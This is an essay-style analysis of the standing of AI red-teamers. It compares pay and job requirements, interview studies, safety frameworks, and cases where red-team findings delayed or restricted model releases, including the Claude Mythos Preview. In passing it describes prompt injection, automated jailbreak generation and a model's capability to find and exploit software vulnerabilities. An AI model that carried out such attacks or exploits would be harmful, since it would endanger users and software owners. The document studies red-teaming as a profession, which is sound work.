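Google DeepMind's advertisements are more useful for comparing requirements than pay. The base salary for its *Research Scientist, Evaluations, Security and Privacy, DeepMind* post is $207,000 to $300,000. The company wants four years' experience with research agendas across several teams or projects, three years designing benchmarks, two years in security and privacy, and at least one paper submitted for publication.

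Google DeepMind's *Senior Research Scientist, Frontier AI, DeepMind* (2026), an advertisement for a job building methods in Toronto, asks for a doctorate or equivalent experience and two years of leading a research agenda. The evaluation job asks for experience with an agenda, which is a lower bar than leading one, but the Toronto job is also explicitly senior. Both jobs require a research background, so Google DeepMind apparently doesn't regard evaluation as work for people who couldn't get a research job.

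Google DeepMind advertises a different job for its red team, *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind*. The engineer will carry out quick security assessments of AI agents. The job pays $174,000 to $253,000, plus a target bonus of 15%. One type of attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read.

Google DeepMind has advertised at least one post senior to these engineers, a Security Lead who directs a unit of AI researchers and offensive security engineers, at $248,000 to $349,000. The lead still takes part in the technical work, and deals with the heads of product areas to "influence launch criteria". A breaker in this job would have two parts of research authority: directing people and having a say in releases. But she would still be leading a red team, and the rival hypothesis is consistent with breakers rising to that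 level but not above it.

### From attacking by hand to building attackers

OpenAI's two red-teaming posts have overlapping duties. The researcher builds software to automate the attacks that the specialist makes by hand, but OpenAI also expects the specialist to write code and improve automated tests. It will accept a specialist who knows more about evaluation than about hacking.

The greater difference is in what each produces. The automated red-teaming researcher builds a system that continuously finds attacks. Another team can then train the company's classifiers on those attacks and measure whether the classifiers have become harder to beat. The specialist uses automation too, but she also tries out the model as an experienced attacker would and decides whether a bad test result would matter in practice. For example, if a model explains a technique that any competent hacker could look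 up, an automated test could count that as a failure of the safeguards. The specialist has to decide whether the explanation gave an attacker anything new.

Google DeepMind divides the work between people and software similarly. Its red-team engineers look for new kinds of failure by hand, then write an automated test for each flaw they find, to catch it if it returns in a later version of the product.

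Some companies now want their best attackers to put what they know into software. In *Offensive Security Agent Engineer*, OpenAI seeks an expert in offensive security, at one of its higher engineering grades, "to build agents". Experienced attackers can earn well in such roles without a research title. A job-board copy of OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Security* lists $277,600 to $490,000 for a principal engineer who simulates attacks on products such as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and automates part of the work. The top of that range is higher than the maximum for OpenAI's red-teaming researchers in spring.

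It is less clear that building an automated attacker raises pay in itself. At OpenAI, the pay range for automated red-teaming starts $97,000 higher than the specialist's and ends $125,000 higher. But Google offers a research engineer who builds automated red-teaming tools $174,000 to $252,000, almost exactly what it offers the red-team engineer for attacking agents. If employers paid extra for automation, we would expect a gap there too. OpenAI's higher pay probably has more to do with the job's higher research grade and the responsibility for choosing a direction.

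Automation could still improve breakers' standing by making their work easier to see, because even a tester who finds no flaws can show her manager the attack system she built. But it could hurt those who continue to test by hand. Once software can find most familiar jailbreaks, a company may regard the remaining manual work as minor work for specialists, even if it includes the search for entirely new kinds of attack. We can't tell from a single year's advertisements which effect is stronger.

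### Salaries for staff, bounties for outsiders

OpenAI and Anthropic offer their staff red-teamers annual salaries and don't mention a payment for each flaw. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicted this, but it isn't strong support for the theory, since companies pay most of their employees that way. Staff red-teamers receive their salaries even when a search finds nothing, so their terms are less risky than those of outsiders in bounty programmes.

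Employees in the staff tier may have little say over OpenAI's research agenda, but they have a lot of say over which findings from the outside tier count as valuable. OpenAI's biosafety specialist manages the company's bio bounty, which rewards outside researchers who find biological risks in its models. She oversees the questions they have to attack, reviews their applications, and can invite experts OpenAI already knows. Before OpenAI makes an award, she leads the final review of the biological risk, which covers the finding's severity and novelty. The cyber specialist helps with a separate safety bug bounty.

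A bug bounty can help an outsider get hired as well as paid. Anthropic requires a public record from applicants for its Red Team Engineer job, and it accepts disclosed bug bounty reports as part of that record. An outsider who finds an equally good flaw under a confidentiality agreement still gets the payment, but she may have nothing she can put in her application.

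## Interviews and surveys: how breakers describe their standing

Job advertisements describe what employers promise breakers, and interviews can show how managers treat them once hired, but researchers have only recently begun to conduct such interviews. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues wrote that few if any studies in their field, human-computer interaction, had examined red-teaming itself, and that non-disclosure agreements often hid the practice from outsiders.

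One of the most detailed accounts since then comes from China. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people who attack generative AI systems or manage that work. Two interviewees described bosses who wanted the attack to fail, and two described red teams of interns or junior staff.

### Seventeen interviews in China

Ren and colleagues found their first participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to introduce others. They turned away two people who tested AI systems in textile factories, because flaws in those systems would damage cloth rather than harm users. Of the 17 they kept, eight worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside firms that attack clients' systems, and two took part in government projects. Their average age was 26, and only two were women. More than half had been red-teaming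 for less than a year, and nobody had done it for more than four years.

The researchers used the first two interviews to refine their questions. The other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average and covered the participants' daily work, their dealings with other departments and the distressing material they saw. Two researchers separately labelled the themes in an initial batch of transcripts, settled their disagreements by discussion, and produced 266 labels in 31 categories. This method is good for learning how something happens in a workplace but poor for estimating how often, because the 17 participants, some of whom knew each other, were not a random sample.

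None of the sample questions the researchers published is about rank or promotion. Participants probably brought up most of what they said about status on their own while describing their work, so it's less likely that the interviewers suggested the idea. But this also means that participants with high standing may never have thought to mention it.

### When managers do not want a finding

Eleven participants said they started testing only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before public release. Ren and colleagues argue that this timing causes resistance, because fixing a serious flaw at that stage is expensive and delays the launch. The theory of advocates also gives employers a reason to test late, so timing alone is weak evidence of low status. Pressure to produce a particular result is stronger evidence.

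A 28-year-old who attacked systems for an outsourcing firm said his boss suggested at the start of one test that the red team should not be too harsh on the defenders. On the fifth day, he said, the boss hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. A firm that depends on contracts has an obvious reason to avoid embarrassing a client, so his experience may reflect outsourcing more than red-teaming in general.

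In the second case, a 22-year-old red-teamer, also at an outsourcing firm, and his colleagues got weather forecasting software to produce false reports of weather disasters, with some entertaining touches. The leaders liked these at first and thought they might attract users on social media. Then the team got in through a back door and paused the sensors that fed the AI system. The weakness was in the system's basic design, and the defenders, known as the blue team, couldn't repair it. According to the red-teamer, the leaders were furious and ordered his team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he said.

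If his account is accurate, the most serious finding met the strongest resistance, which is the opposite of what a company should want. But Ren and colleagues did not interview the leaders. Someone responsible for a working weather service might have good reason to stop people from switching off its sensors, whatever she thought of their research.

A third participant, an engineer who also did red-teaming, tested an app that lets people try on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results fell short of what Apple's App Store required, which put a lot of pressure on the team. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. The findings were hard to ignore because Apple had set the standard and could refuse the app. Breakers with little authority of their own may be able to rely on the authority of an outside body.

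An outside standard can also limit what breakers look for. One participant checked the comments that a social media company's AI system wrote under users' posts. Managers gave his group of four a list of banned keywords, which they divided among themselves, and they discussed nothing beyond it. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a similar list of four or five thousand terms. People in these jobs choose neither the research question nor the definition of harm, so their work is almost purely a service function. An e-commerce engineer explained why a company might be satisfied with that. She said regulators were unlikely to single out her company, so it aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety rather than the least.

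Others had broader jobs. A red-teamer at another technology company studied new AI systems, designed and ran attacks on them, and recommended fixes to other departments. He called the work very meaningful. The university researchers also generally had more freedom, and two of them said that red-teamers outside industry often report their findings directly to regulators.

### Who gets the work

The outsourced red-teamer whose boss wanted the blue team to win also described a government project in which six junior red-teamers faced seventeen senior engineers. The difference in seniority matters more than the difference in numbers, because a junior tester who finds a flaw in a senior engineer's design has to persuade someone who outranks her. A large blue team could be sensible, since repairing a system usually takes more people than attacking it, but putting only junior people on the attack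 is harder to justify.

Another participant belonged to a red team of four part-time interns at a government research institute and a university. Research institutes often rely on students, and the interviews do not show whether students also did much of the building there.

Ren and colleagues conclude that red teams are consistently small and that blue teams are usually larger, but their evidence is thin. They studied red teams ranging from four to 50 people and give the size of the opposing blue team only for the government project.

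They found another kind of inequality in who did the unpleasant work. At the e-commerce company, the team that reviewed AI-generated pornography was mostly men at first. Some said the material was affecting their health or sex lives, and they left or managers moved them to other work. Managers thought women were more "stable" and less likely to quit, so they gradually gave the whole task to women. The engineer who described this was one of these women, and an older male colleague had recruited her before he resigned.

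Employers tend to give the least attractive tasks to people who can't easily refuse them, so this case suggests that at least one kind of red-teaming has low status. But it is one account from one company, and the task was close to content moderation, the job of reviewing what users post online. A researcher who looks for ways to steal a model's training data would not have to do this kind of work.

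### A red team that took the lead

The same outsourced red-teamer also gave the best counter-example. His team needed large amounts of misinformation to test how well a model handled it. He could scrape some from the web, but convincing fakes were scarce. He noticed that ChatGPT could rewrite one good fake into many versions without making it worse. The whole team adopted the method, and eventually the red team began to lead the exercises instead of the blue team.

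The participant found a better way to attack and his group gained influence, which is roughly how the optimistic hypothesis says breakers should rise. His contribution was also a tool that colleagues could see and use, which fits the earlier argument about visible work. Few of the others had anything similar. Eleven of 15 participants had high hopes for automated attack tools but did not rely on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or badly suited to their needs. But leading a test exercise carries much less authority than directing research, and the participant did not say that his team could now choose what the company built or delay a launch.

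The stories about the boss's hint, the six junior red-teamers and the team that took the lead therefore all come from one man, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence. He moved from project to project, so the stories may describe different clients. They at least show that the same person can have a weak position in one exercise and a strong one in another.

Ren and colleagues also did not interview a matching group of method builders, and a 24-year-old developer might complain just as much about bosses and deadlines. The participants had too little experience to show whether breakers eventually win promotion. Their youth may have more to do with how new the field is than with its prestige.

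The sample also did not come from the best-known Western labs. The e-commerce engineer thought that market leaders such as Microsoft and Baidu could devote staff and computing power to security, while companies trying to catch up aimed only to avoid mistakes and keep their users. She did not work for the firms she was describing, but if she was right, red-teamers at the leading labs should have more resources than most of the people in this study.

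### Interviews outside China

A later set of interviews covers more countries but has a similar problem with access. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people in eight countries who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. They searched public repositories, ranked the people behind the collections by downloads, citations and similar measures, and invited 76 of them. Three of the 16 who worked in industry accepted (19%), compared with 19 of the other 60 (32%). Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students. Confidentiality may explain some of the refusals, since companies often do this work privately, but people in industry may also have had less time.

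Some of these breakers had a fairly low opinion of the simplest form of their own work. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore with a background in machine learning said that red-teaming was "all about rewriting prompts" and did not contribute much to the technology, and he valued improvements in training more. An American PhD student said that many attacks captured only narrow behaviours, and reported caring more about finding scalable ways to fix the flaws. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues connect such preferences to the emphasis in machine learning on performance, generality, efficiency and novelty.

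Twenty of the 22, however, thought of red-teaming as a search problem. There are far too many possible prompts to try one by one, so the intellectual work is in designing a strategy that finds many different failures efficiently. A breaker who thinks this way is also building a method. Perhaps machine learning researchers look down only on handwritten attacks that nobody can generalise, and not on breaking itself. That would fit the advertised pay gap between researchers who automate attacks and specialists who test models directly. Two people's remarks are not enough to establish this, and the postdoc's own career suggests otherwise: he entered the field through a red-teaming competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and expanded the work into larger research projects.

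Researchers have interviewed people at leading AI companies about other subjects. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with at least seven current and four former research scientists at frontier AI companies. The interviewers promised anonymity and asked about the automation of research, risks and regulation, and how companies decide to deploy models, but not about how employers rank the people who test models. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers which harms evaluations address. Its ten interviewees included people who build or run evaluations at companies, universities and non-profits in North America and Europe. A similar promise of anonymity might persuade staff evaluators to talk about their standing.

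*PersonaTeaming* (2026), which presents a tool for writing attacks from the viewpoint of different kinds of user, bears more directly on status. It describes red-teaming in industry as competing for time and attention within product release cycles, and as increasingly shared among policy analysts, product managers and other staff as well as AI researchers. The first point agrees with what the Chinese red-teamers said, although the paper partly relies on earlier research for it. Sharing the work could raise its status, because managers may take a problem more seriously when several departments are looking for it, but it could also lower it if managers come to see red-teaming as an extra duty that needs no specialist.

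### Contracts, distress and confidentiality

Contractors and volunteers are probably in a weaker position than any employee, but researchers who write about their conditions mostly argue by analogy. Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies have begun to move red-teaming from their own staff to data-work vendors, often overseas, and that smaller companies may buy it from specialist firms. OpenAI also asked more than 50 outside experts for help before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Social media companies had earlier outsourced content moderation in a similar way, and Gillespie and colleagues expect outsourced red-teaming to have similar results: less job security, worse conditions and "few or no avenues for career development".

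The lack of a career path would matter most for research authority, since a contractor without one cannot rise to a leadership position. The forecast is plausible, but the researchers did not track any contractors' careers to test it. The comparison may also fit a crowdworker who labels chatbot answers much better than a security firm that sells its expertise to several AI companies.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about mental health. A red-teamer may have to repeatedly imagine herself as an abuser, get a model to help her, and write down what it produced. The paper compares each part of this work with another profession: actors play cruel characters, therapists think about other people's suffering, war photographers document it, and content moderators look at disturbing material all day. It also cites an experiment in which people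 showed signs of stress when they gave electric shocks to a character they knew was virtual.

These comparisons show why red-teaming might cause distress, but not how many red-teamers it affects. For direct evidence, Pendse and colleagues rely on interviews from an earlier work by Zhang and other researchers (not the 2024 workshop proposal). Those interviewees reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and guilt. The better they were at the job, the worse they felt about themselves, and one described the work as scarring their brain for money. But when Anthropic measured the well-being of people who attacked one of its early models, they felt positive about the tasks. The difference could come from the material, the support on offer, or the fact that Anthropic, a company, was asking the questions.

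Pendse and colleagues also quote four red-teamers from Meta, who asked the audience at the hacking convention DEF CON 32 to "be kind to your red teams!" because such teams deal with some of humanity's worst subjects. They were talking about strain, which is different from rank, since people admire war photographers even though they see terrible things.

An employer's response to the strain is a better sign of status. Most of the companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support. "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health," said the red-teamer who had attacked the weather system. Contractors may not even have health insurance through their work. Pendse and colleagues suggest a professional body like SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. Its members can qualify for health insurance if they earn about $27,540 or work more than 106 days,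 not necessarily consecutive. A similar body could let red-teamers build up benefits across several short contracts, even if no single client would provide them.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) connects such conditions to power, warning that the power gap between designers and evaluators can grow when companies put technical efficiency ahead of the evaluators. Its evidence that these workers lack adequate pay and support comes from earlier research on content work in general, so it does not independently confirm the other accounts.

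Non-disclosure agreements may do more lasting harm to a breaker's standing than the distress does. They leave gaps in her job applications and make it hard for her to warn other contractors about a bad client or find out whether they have better terms. Pendse and colleagues point out that these agreements cover the flaws but may not cover how the work felt, so red-teamers from different companies might be able to discuss their experience of it. Secrecy also makes the evidence hard to judge, because it hides mistreatment but would also hide a case where a red-teamer stopped a dangerous release and won the whole company's respect.

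### Ethics staff

Companies have employed people to raise objections to AI products since before chatbots became popular. Staff who work on AI ethics, or "responsible AI", look for ways a product could be unfair or harmful. Like red-teamers, they report unwelcome findings, though they seldom attack systems to get them.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues studied such workers and found that companies often adopted ethical policies without putting them into practice. Because the workers had little formal power, they depended on "influence and charismatic authority". They behaved like entrepreneurs inside the company, each trying to win support for an unpopular cause at high personal risk. The risk could be greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds. Launch deadlines left little time for ethical concerns, which were also hard to express in the numbers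 managers tracked. Reorganisations broke up the relationships the workers had built.

Ren and colleagues also cite Widder and co-authors, who describe ethics duties as low-status "chores" that companies often give to women and other underrepresented staff. Like the pornography reviews at the Chinese e-commerce company, these duties went to people with little power to pass them on.

A breaker has one advantage over an ethics worker, which is that she can show a sceptical manager a working attack, while an ethics worker may have only an argument that a product will treat some people unfairly. The weather forecasting case suggests that a demonstration does not always help, since the leaders apparently understood the flaw and objected to the people who had found it.

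The leading labs have also given breakers more formal protection than most ethics workers seem to have had. Anthropic, for example, requires staff to criticise its risk reports, which gives critics a place in the process even if they lack charm or allies in management. The company can, however, change this policy.

### Would programmers choose to test software?

Surveys of software testers have more respondents, though they cover a different occupation. Testers check whether a program works as its designers intended and report defects. Luiz Fernando Capretz, a professor of software engineering in Canada, and his co-authors have asked students and professionals in several countries whether they would choose a career in testing.

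The first comparison, *Comparing Popularity of Testing Careers among Canadian, Chinese, Indian Students* (Capretz, Waychal and Jia, 2019), surveyed 254 undergraduates, very few of whom said yes to a testing career. *What Malaysian Software Students Think about Testing?* (Capretz, Basri and colleagues, 2020) found a much more favourable attitude among 82 students at two Malaysian universities. The main source on professionals is *International Comparative Studies on the Software Testing Profession* (Capretz, Waychal and colleagues, 2021), a survey of 220 people in four countries. *Myths and Facts about a Career in Software Testing* (de Souza Santos, Capretz and colleagues, 2023) collected the student results from seven countries. In the table, "yes" and "no" each combine the firm and the milder answers.

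| Group and country | People surveyed | Would choose testing | Maybe | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Malaysia | 82 | 40% | 52% | 8% |
| Students, Brazil | 92 | 27% | 46% | 27% |
| Students, United Arab Emirates | 132 | 23% | 53% | 24% |
| Students, Pakistan | 88 | 22% | 47% | 31% |
| Students, Canada | 85 | 9% | 33% | 58% |
| Students, India | 70 | 7% | 47% | 45% |
| Students, China | 99 | 2% | 74% | 24% |
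| Professionals, Canada | 20 | 25% | 30% | 45% |
| Professionals, Cuba | 144 | 22% | 15% | 64% |
| Professionals, China | 34 | 15% | 59% | 26% |

Of the 648 students in the pooled data, about 19% would choose testing, 30% would not, and half might. The Indian figures are identical to those in *Why a Testing Career Is Not the First Choice of Engineers* (2016), so the two papers almost certainly describe the same 70 students, who should be counted only once. The table omits the 22 Indian professionals because they already worked as testers, and the researchers report no answers from them on whether they would take up the career.

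The Canadian students complained most about tedium, which made up half of the drawbacks they named. Second, at 17%, was the belief that companies treat testers as "second-class citizens". This belief was the most common complaint among the Indian students, at 25%. In *What Pakistani Computer Science and Software Engineering Students Think about Software Testing?* (2023), a quarter of respondents gave the same reason and a fifth mentioned lower pay, even though 43% thought the job required critical thinking.

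Students might be repeating a stereotype, so the professionals' answers carry more weight. The Indian testers did the job every day, and 46% of the drawbacks they named concerned second-class treatment, compared with 24% among the Canadian professionals, 15% among the Cubans and 7% among the Chinese. However, the Indian testers were a small group in one country. Poor promotion prospects made up 22% of the Canadians' complaints but were not among the Indians' main ones.

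Low status does not seem to drive most testers out. De Souza Santos and colleagues surveyed 63 software professionals, including testers, programmers and managers, and 93% of the testers intended to stay in testing. They liked the challenging tasks and the number of jobs available. Their main complaint was a lack of recognition (21%), followed by pay (19%) and a lack of visibility (16%). The researchers conclude that testers are happy with their tasks but not with how the industry treats them. Testers who hated the job had presumably left already, so the 93% probably overstates how attractive the career is.

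*Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (2026) reviews evidence that developers find testing mundane, that developers and testers come into conflict, and that such perceptions create an unofficial hierarchy between jobs that should in principle be at the same level. The rival hypothesis describes something similar in AI.

The surveys have an important weakness as evidence of rank. Capretz and his co-authors asked people whether they would choose testing, but did not ask the same people about other specialities, such as database management or web design. Nine per cent might be a normal level of interest in any one speciality. The researchers also recruited people who were easy to reach, such as alumni of one Canadian programme and part-time students in Beijing and Havana. The sample of Canadian professionals was small, and the 25% who would choose testing were five people.

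Even if testers do have low status, some breakers resemble them more than others do. The man who checked an AI system's comments against a keyword list was like a tester, because he too was comparing a product with somebody else's specification. A researcher who invents a new kind of attack is much less like one, because nobody can give her a specification for a flaw that no one has thought of. OpenAI has advertised the same salaries for such work as for its post-training researchers. Breaking may also appeal to people who find ordinary testing boring. "Fun to break things" made up 7% of the advantages the Canadian students saw in testing, and 6% of those the Chinese students saw.

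A fairer test would offer machine learning researchers a choice between a red-teaming job and a model-training job at the same company, with the same pay. Their reasons for choosing would show whether they expected red-teaming to be duller or to offer no career advancement.

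## Organisation charts and release decisions: what breakers can stop

Company rules and past releases are more direct evidence than interviews of whether breakers can stop anything. At Anthropic, Logan Graham leads the Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's most advanced models for dangerous abilities. His job includes working out when a model is too dangerous to release, according to Mint's late-2024 report *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, but he doesn't make the final decision. Other large AI companies divide the work the same way.

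### Four powers

A breaker could have any of four powers over a release. *Access* is the chance to test the model itself, early enough and with few enough restrictions to find its worst flaws. *A right to report* is a route to the people who make the decision that the launch managers cannot block. *The power to delay* lets her hold up a release until somebody answers her objection. *A veto* lets her stop it even if the chief executive has heard the objection and disagrees.

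A company can write these powers into its rules, but breakers can also have them informally. An expert whom the chief executive trusts might delay a launch with one message. A formal right to report findings might have no effect if they go to a committee that never acts on them.

How many releases breakers can stop also depends on what the company does when its tests are inconclusive. Suppose testing shows that 10% of models are dangerous and 60% are safe, and leaves the other 30% in doubt. Breakers will hold up 10% of models if they have to prove that a model is dangerous, but the same tests will hold up 40% if the company has to prove that it is safe.

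Safety evaluations often give inconclusive results. Transformer's *Going in blind* reports that when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models in February 2026, both companies repeatedly wrote that they could not rule out various dangers. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "High" level of cyber risk but treated it as if it had, so the evaluators changed how the company handled the model without having to prove the danger.

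### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff make recommendations, which the chief executive, or someone he chooses, can accept or reject. The board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework leaves the judgement to councils of senior staff, who review the case that a model is safe. Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) has staff send test results and a recommendation to executive officers, who make the decision or delegate it.

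The table sets out what those 2025 frameworks and Anthropic's current policy give breakers. Companies can revise such documents whenever they like.

| Company | Access before release | Right to report | Power to delay | Veto | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Through the Safety Advisory Group | None stated | None | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
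| Anthropic | Yes, including versions without safety training | Through a report to the two people who decide | None stated | None | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Through the safety councils | None stated | None | Councils of senior staff |
| Microsoft | Yes | Through documents sent to executives | None stated | None | Executive officers or their delegates |

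Ordinary builders have no veto either, but the lab releases the model if nobody objects, so they can get their way without persuading anyone.

A firm rule can remove some of that advantage. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. An evaluator who showed that a model had reached that level could therefore force a pause without having any authority herself.

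Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan, who is best known for research on how models improve as they grow, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, so a builder took over half of the final decision. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Breakers therefore have to persuade the executives and can no longer point to a promise.

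The old promise may have been weaker than it looked, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer also judged whether a model had reached the danger level. But an executive who wanted to ignore a bad result would have had to dispute the evidence or publicly break the promise. Now he can accept the evidence and still release the model if he thinks the benefits justify it.

Since late April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an outside review of a risk report. The trust also approves the company's choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers make it harder for managers to pick a friendly reviewer, but they don't give the trust control over a release.

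In the 2025 edition of its policy, Anthropic promised employees a separate process for anonymously reporting possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In early 2026 it added more channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This process helps a breaker whose managers skip a required test. It is less useful when she thinks the company followed every rule and still made a dangerous decision, which will happen more often if the policy contains fewer firm commitments.

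### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

Graham helped found the Frontier Red Team in 2022. *Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models*, a *Fortune* article (Goldman, 2025), reports that the team had about 15 researchers by September 2025. They included a bioengineering expert and three physicists, though the quality Graham most wanted was "craftiness". He said his team was meant to protect society from Anthropic's own products, whereas a traditional red team protects an organisation from outside attackers.

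The team belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. The company's other safety and security teams, including the one that improves Claude's ability to refuse harmful requests, reported to its technical leaders. The red teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind were closer to technical security and research.

Clark told Goldman that the placement was "very intentional". He wanted the team to produce evidence that would guide the company's decisions and public debate. Unlike similar groups elsewhere, the team had explicit orders to publicise what it found. In August 2025 it started its own blog and gave its first talk at DEF CON.

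Jen Weedon, who studies red-teaming at Columbia University, pointed out that a red team's place in the organisation shapes its incentives. She said that Anthropic, by putting its red team under policy, was treating catastrophic risks as political, reputational and regulatory problems as well as technical ones. This placement probably gave the company leverage in Washington. A red team under the head of policy is less bound by the builders' launch schedule, but it might come to prefer findings that impress officials.

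In March 2026 Anthropic moved the team into the new Anthropic Institute, along with its researchers on the economy and on AI's effects on society. Clark leads the Institute as Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck took charge of a separate Public Policy team, which handles the company's positions on issues such as export controls. The red team kept Clark as its boss but no longer shared a division with the people who argue for the laws Anthropic wants. This partly answers Weedon's concern, but the Institute still exists to tell the world what Anthropic is learning, so findings that interest the public may continue to bring the team more credit than findings that only help engineers.

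The Alignment Stress Testing team's criticism of the evaluators' report on Claude Opus 4.6 went directly to the two people who decide whether to release a model. A member of the Frontier Red Team is much more likely to appear in a newspaper, but a stress-tester with a good argument may have more influence on the decision.

But her role may have changed since February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on changes to how such reports are reviewed and on the review before the company uses a new model internally. It also includes Claude's review of part of the risk assessment. A company that can get criticism from its own model might need fewer human critics, or might listen to them less. But a model is a poor independent judge of an argument about whether models like itself are safe, so human critics may become more important.

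### A ten-day delay and a stricter launch

The earliest good example of a red team holding up a release at Anthropic involves Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, recounts the episode from a *TIME* investigation. In February 2025, five members of the Frontier Red Team were at a conference in Santa Clara when they received results from a controlled trial suggesting that the model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the results for hours but couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held the release for ten days.

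The finding is the most likely reason for the delay. The story doesn't name the person who ordered it, but Anthropic's policy at the time gave deployment decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Doubt was apparently enough to persuade them, since the team had not shown that the model was dangerous. That is a fair amount of influence for a breaker, though a ten-day delay is minor compared with cancelling a model. The story also flatters the company, and Graham himself recalled the scare as "a fun and interesting day".

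Goldman reports that three months later the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, stricter protections that the company had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic tightened security to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. It also added safeguards to block questions whose answers could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon. The company called the decision "precautionary and provisional".

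Here the breakers changed the terms of a release but did not prevent it. The policy linked dangerous capabilities to particular protections, which made it harder for the company to praise the finding and do nothing. The builders had also prepared, and Anthropic had published plans for these safeguards, including classifiers, in October 2024. Without those classifiers, the same finding would have forced a choice between a long delay and a risky launch, and the red team would have been much less certain to get its way. A breaker's influence can depend on whether a builder has already made a solution.

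### Claude Mythos Preview

The strongest evidence that breakers influence release decisions is Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who stress-tests models for Anthropic, began testing it in February. OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild* reproduces the opening of Bloomberg's report, which describes Carlini as staggered by what the model could do.

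Hindustan Times' *The Hacker Sent by Anthropic to Calm the Government's Nerves*, a republished *Wall Street Journal* profile, describes a talk and a memo by the hacker. In early March he showed security experts how he had used Anthropic's AI to find serious bugs in Linux, an operating system that runs on billions of devices, and in Ghost, a program for publishing websites. He had never found a bug in either before. Two days later he wrote to his colleagues: "I don't think we should release Mythos yet." He argued that Mythos was the first model able to find and exploit vulnerabilities at scale.

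Other tests supported him. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) explains that Mythos scored close to 100% on existing tests of hacking ability, so Anthropic had it search for unknown flaws in real, fully updated software. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), the model turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship had managed two.

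Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's executives were alarmed and decided to limit access to the model, according to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*. On 7 April the company opened it to roughly 50 vetted organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, to give them a head start on finding and repairing flaws in their own systems. Mint's *The Frankenstein problem is old hat* describes the arrangement, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* notes that the company set no date for a general release.

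Carlini's memo came before the decision and recommended roughly what the executives did. That doesn't prove he changed their minds, since other staff had also raised the alarm and the test results might have been enough on their own. But Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks does not seem to have determined their decision. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the model's system card, complains that cyberattacks were not a major category in the policy's February version. If no rule required the restriction, the breakers' evidence and judgement probably mattered a good deal.

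The evidence was also easy to check. The people who maintain Linux can test whether a bug works, whereas a biological trial can leave experts unsure after hours of study. Theory predicts this advantage for breakers who can demonstrate a flaw. An evaluator equally worried about something harder to demonstrate, such as a slow loss of human control over research, might not have obtained the same result.

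Carlini and his colleagues did not stop all use of the model. Anthropic's April risk assessment describes heavy internal use of Mythos Preview for coding and generating data, so the company could accept the security argument and still benefit from the model in its own research. A recommendation to stop using it internally would have been a harder test of the breakers' power, because following it would have slowed the builders down.

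Outsiders also had trouble judging the decision. Schneier on Security welcomed the careful disclosure but objected that the public had seen only the successes and didn't know, for example, how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought Anthropic should have released the model and made it refuse security questions, even if it also refused some harmless ones. A good breaker, then, wouldn't always recommend holding a model back.

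Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether anybody stopped a release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi discusses an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mythos 5, which Anthropic did release, scored 50.3%. Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, or Anthropic might have built it for internal tasks. Any count of models that breakers have stopped will miss cases like this.

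### When an outside finding stopped a model

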